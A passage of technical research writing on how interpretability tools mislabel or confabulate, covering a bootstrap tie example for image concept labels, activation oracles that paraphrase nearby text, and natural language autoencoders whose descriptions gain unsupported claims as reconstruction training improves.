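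Every pet is an animal, so "pet" can never score higher than "animal". The two tie only when the dataset has no active image of another animal, and such images make up 0.3 percent of the population. The chance that "animal" wins outright on n images is therefore

$$1 - 0.997^n.$$

If the software resolves ties in favor of "pet", it returns the right label on 74 percent of datasets with 100 images, 5 percent of datasets with 1,000, and almost none with 10,000. At 10,000 images, "animal" wins in nearly every resample and nearly every fresh dataset. The bootstrap therefore correctly estimates a replication probability close to 100 percent, even though the label is wrong. Scoring by IoU would correct the label. If 12 percent of all images show pets and 50 percent show animals, IoU is 0.77 for "pet" and 0.20 for "animal".

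Written descriptions can have systematic errors too. *Current Activation Oracles Are Hard to Use on Safety-Relevant Tasks* describes oracles that answer by paraphrasing the text near an activation instead of reading deeper internal activity. Because that text stays the same, an oracle could give the same answer on every run. In the secret-word game, the nearby text never contains the answer, so paraphrasing it leads to mistakes. Torrielli and colleagues found that answers copied from the prompt usually had lower agreement than correct ones, but that may not hold when the nearby text suggests a plausible answer.

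A training score can also improve even as descriptions make more unsupported claims. In a natural language autoencoder, one model describes an activation in words and a second tries to reconstruct the activation from the description, and training rewards accurate reconstruction. Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, trained such systems on three language models. As reconstruction improved, the descriptions contained more useful information, but writing defects and claims that the source text did not support also became more common. In four systems released by Anthropic, the source text contradicted or did not support 76 to 93 percent of the claims. An unsupported claim could still be true of the model's internal activity, so these are not exact error rates.

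Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, found that longer training kept improving reconstruction while the descriptions became less useful for some tasks, such as identifying the period in which a book was written. They reduced false claims by adding a reward for true claims and a penalty for false ones, as judged by another language model, during the last 50 training steps. Neither study measured how often the same false claim returns when the description is repeated.
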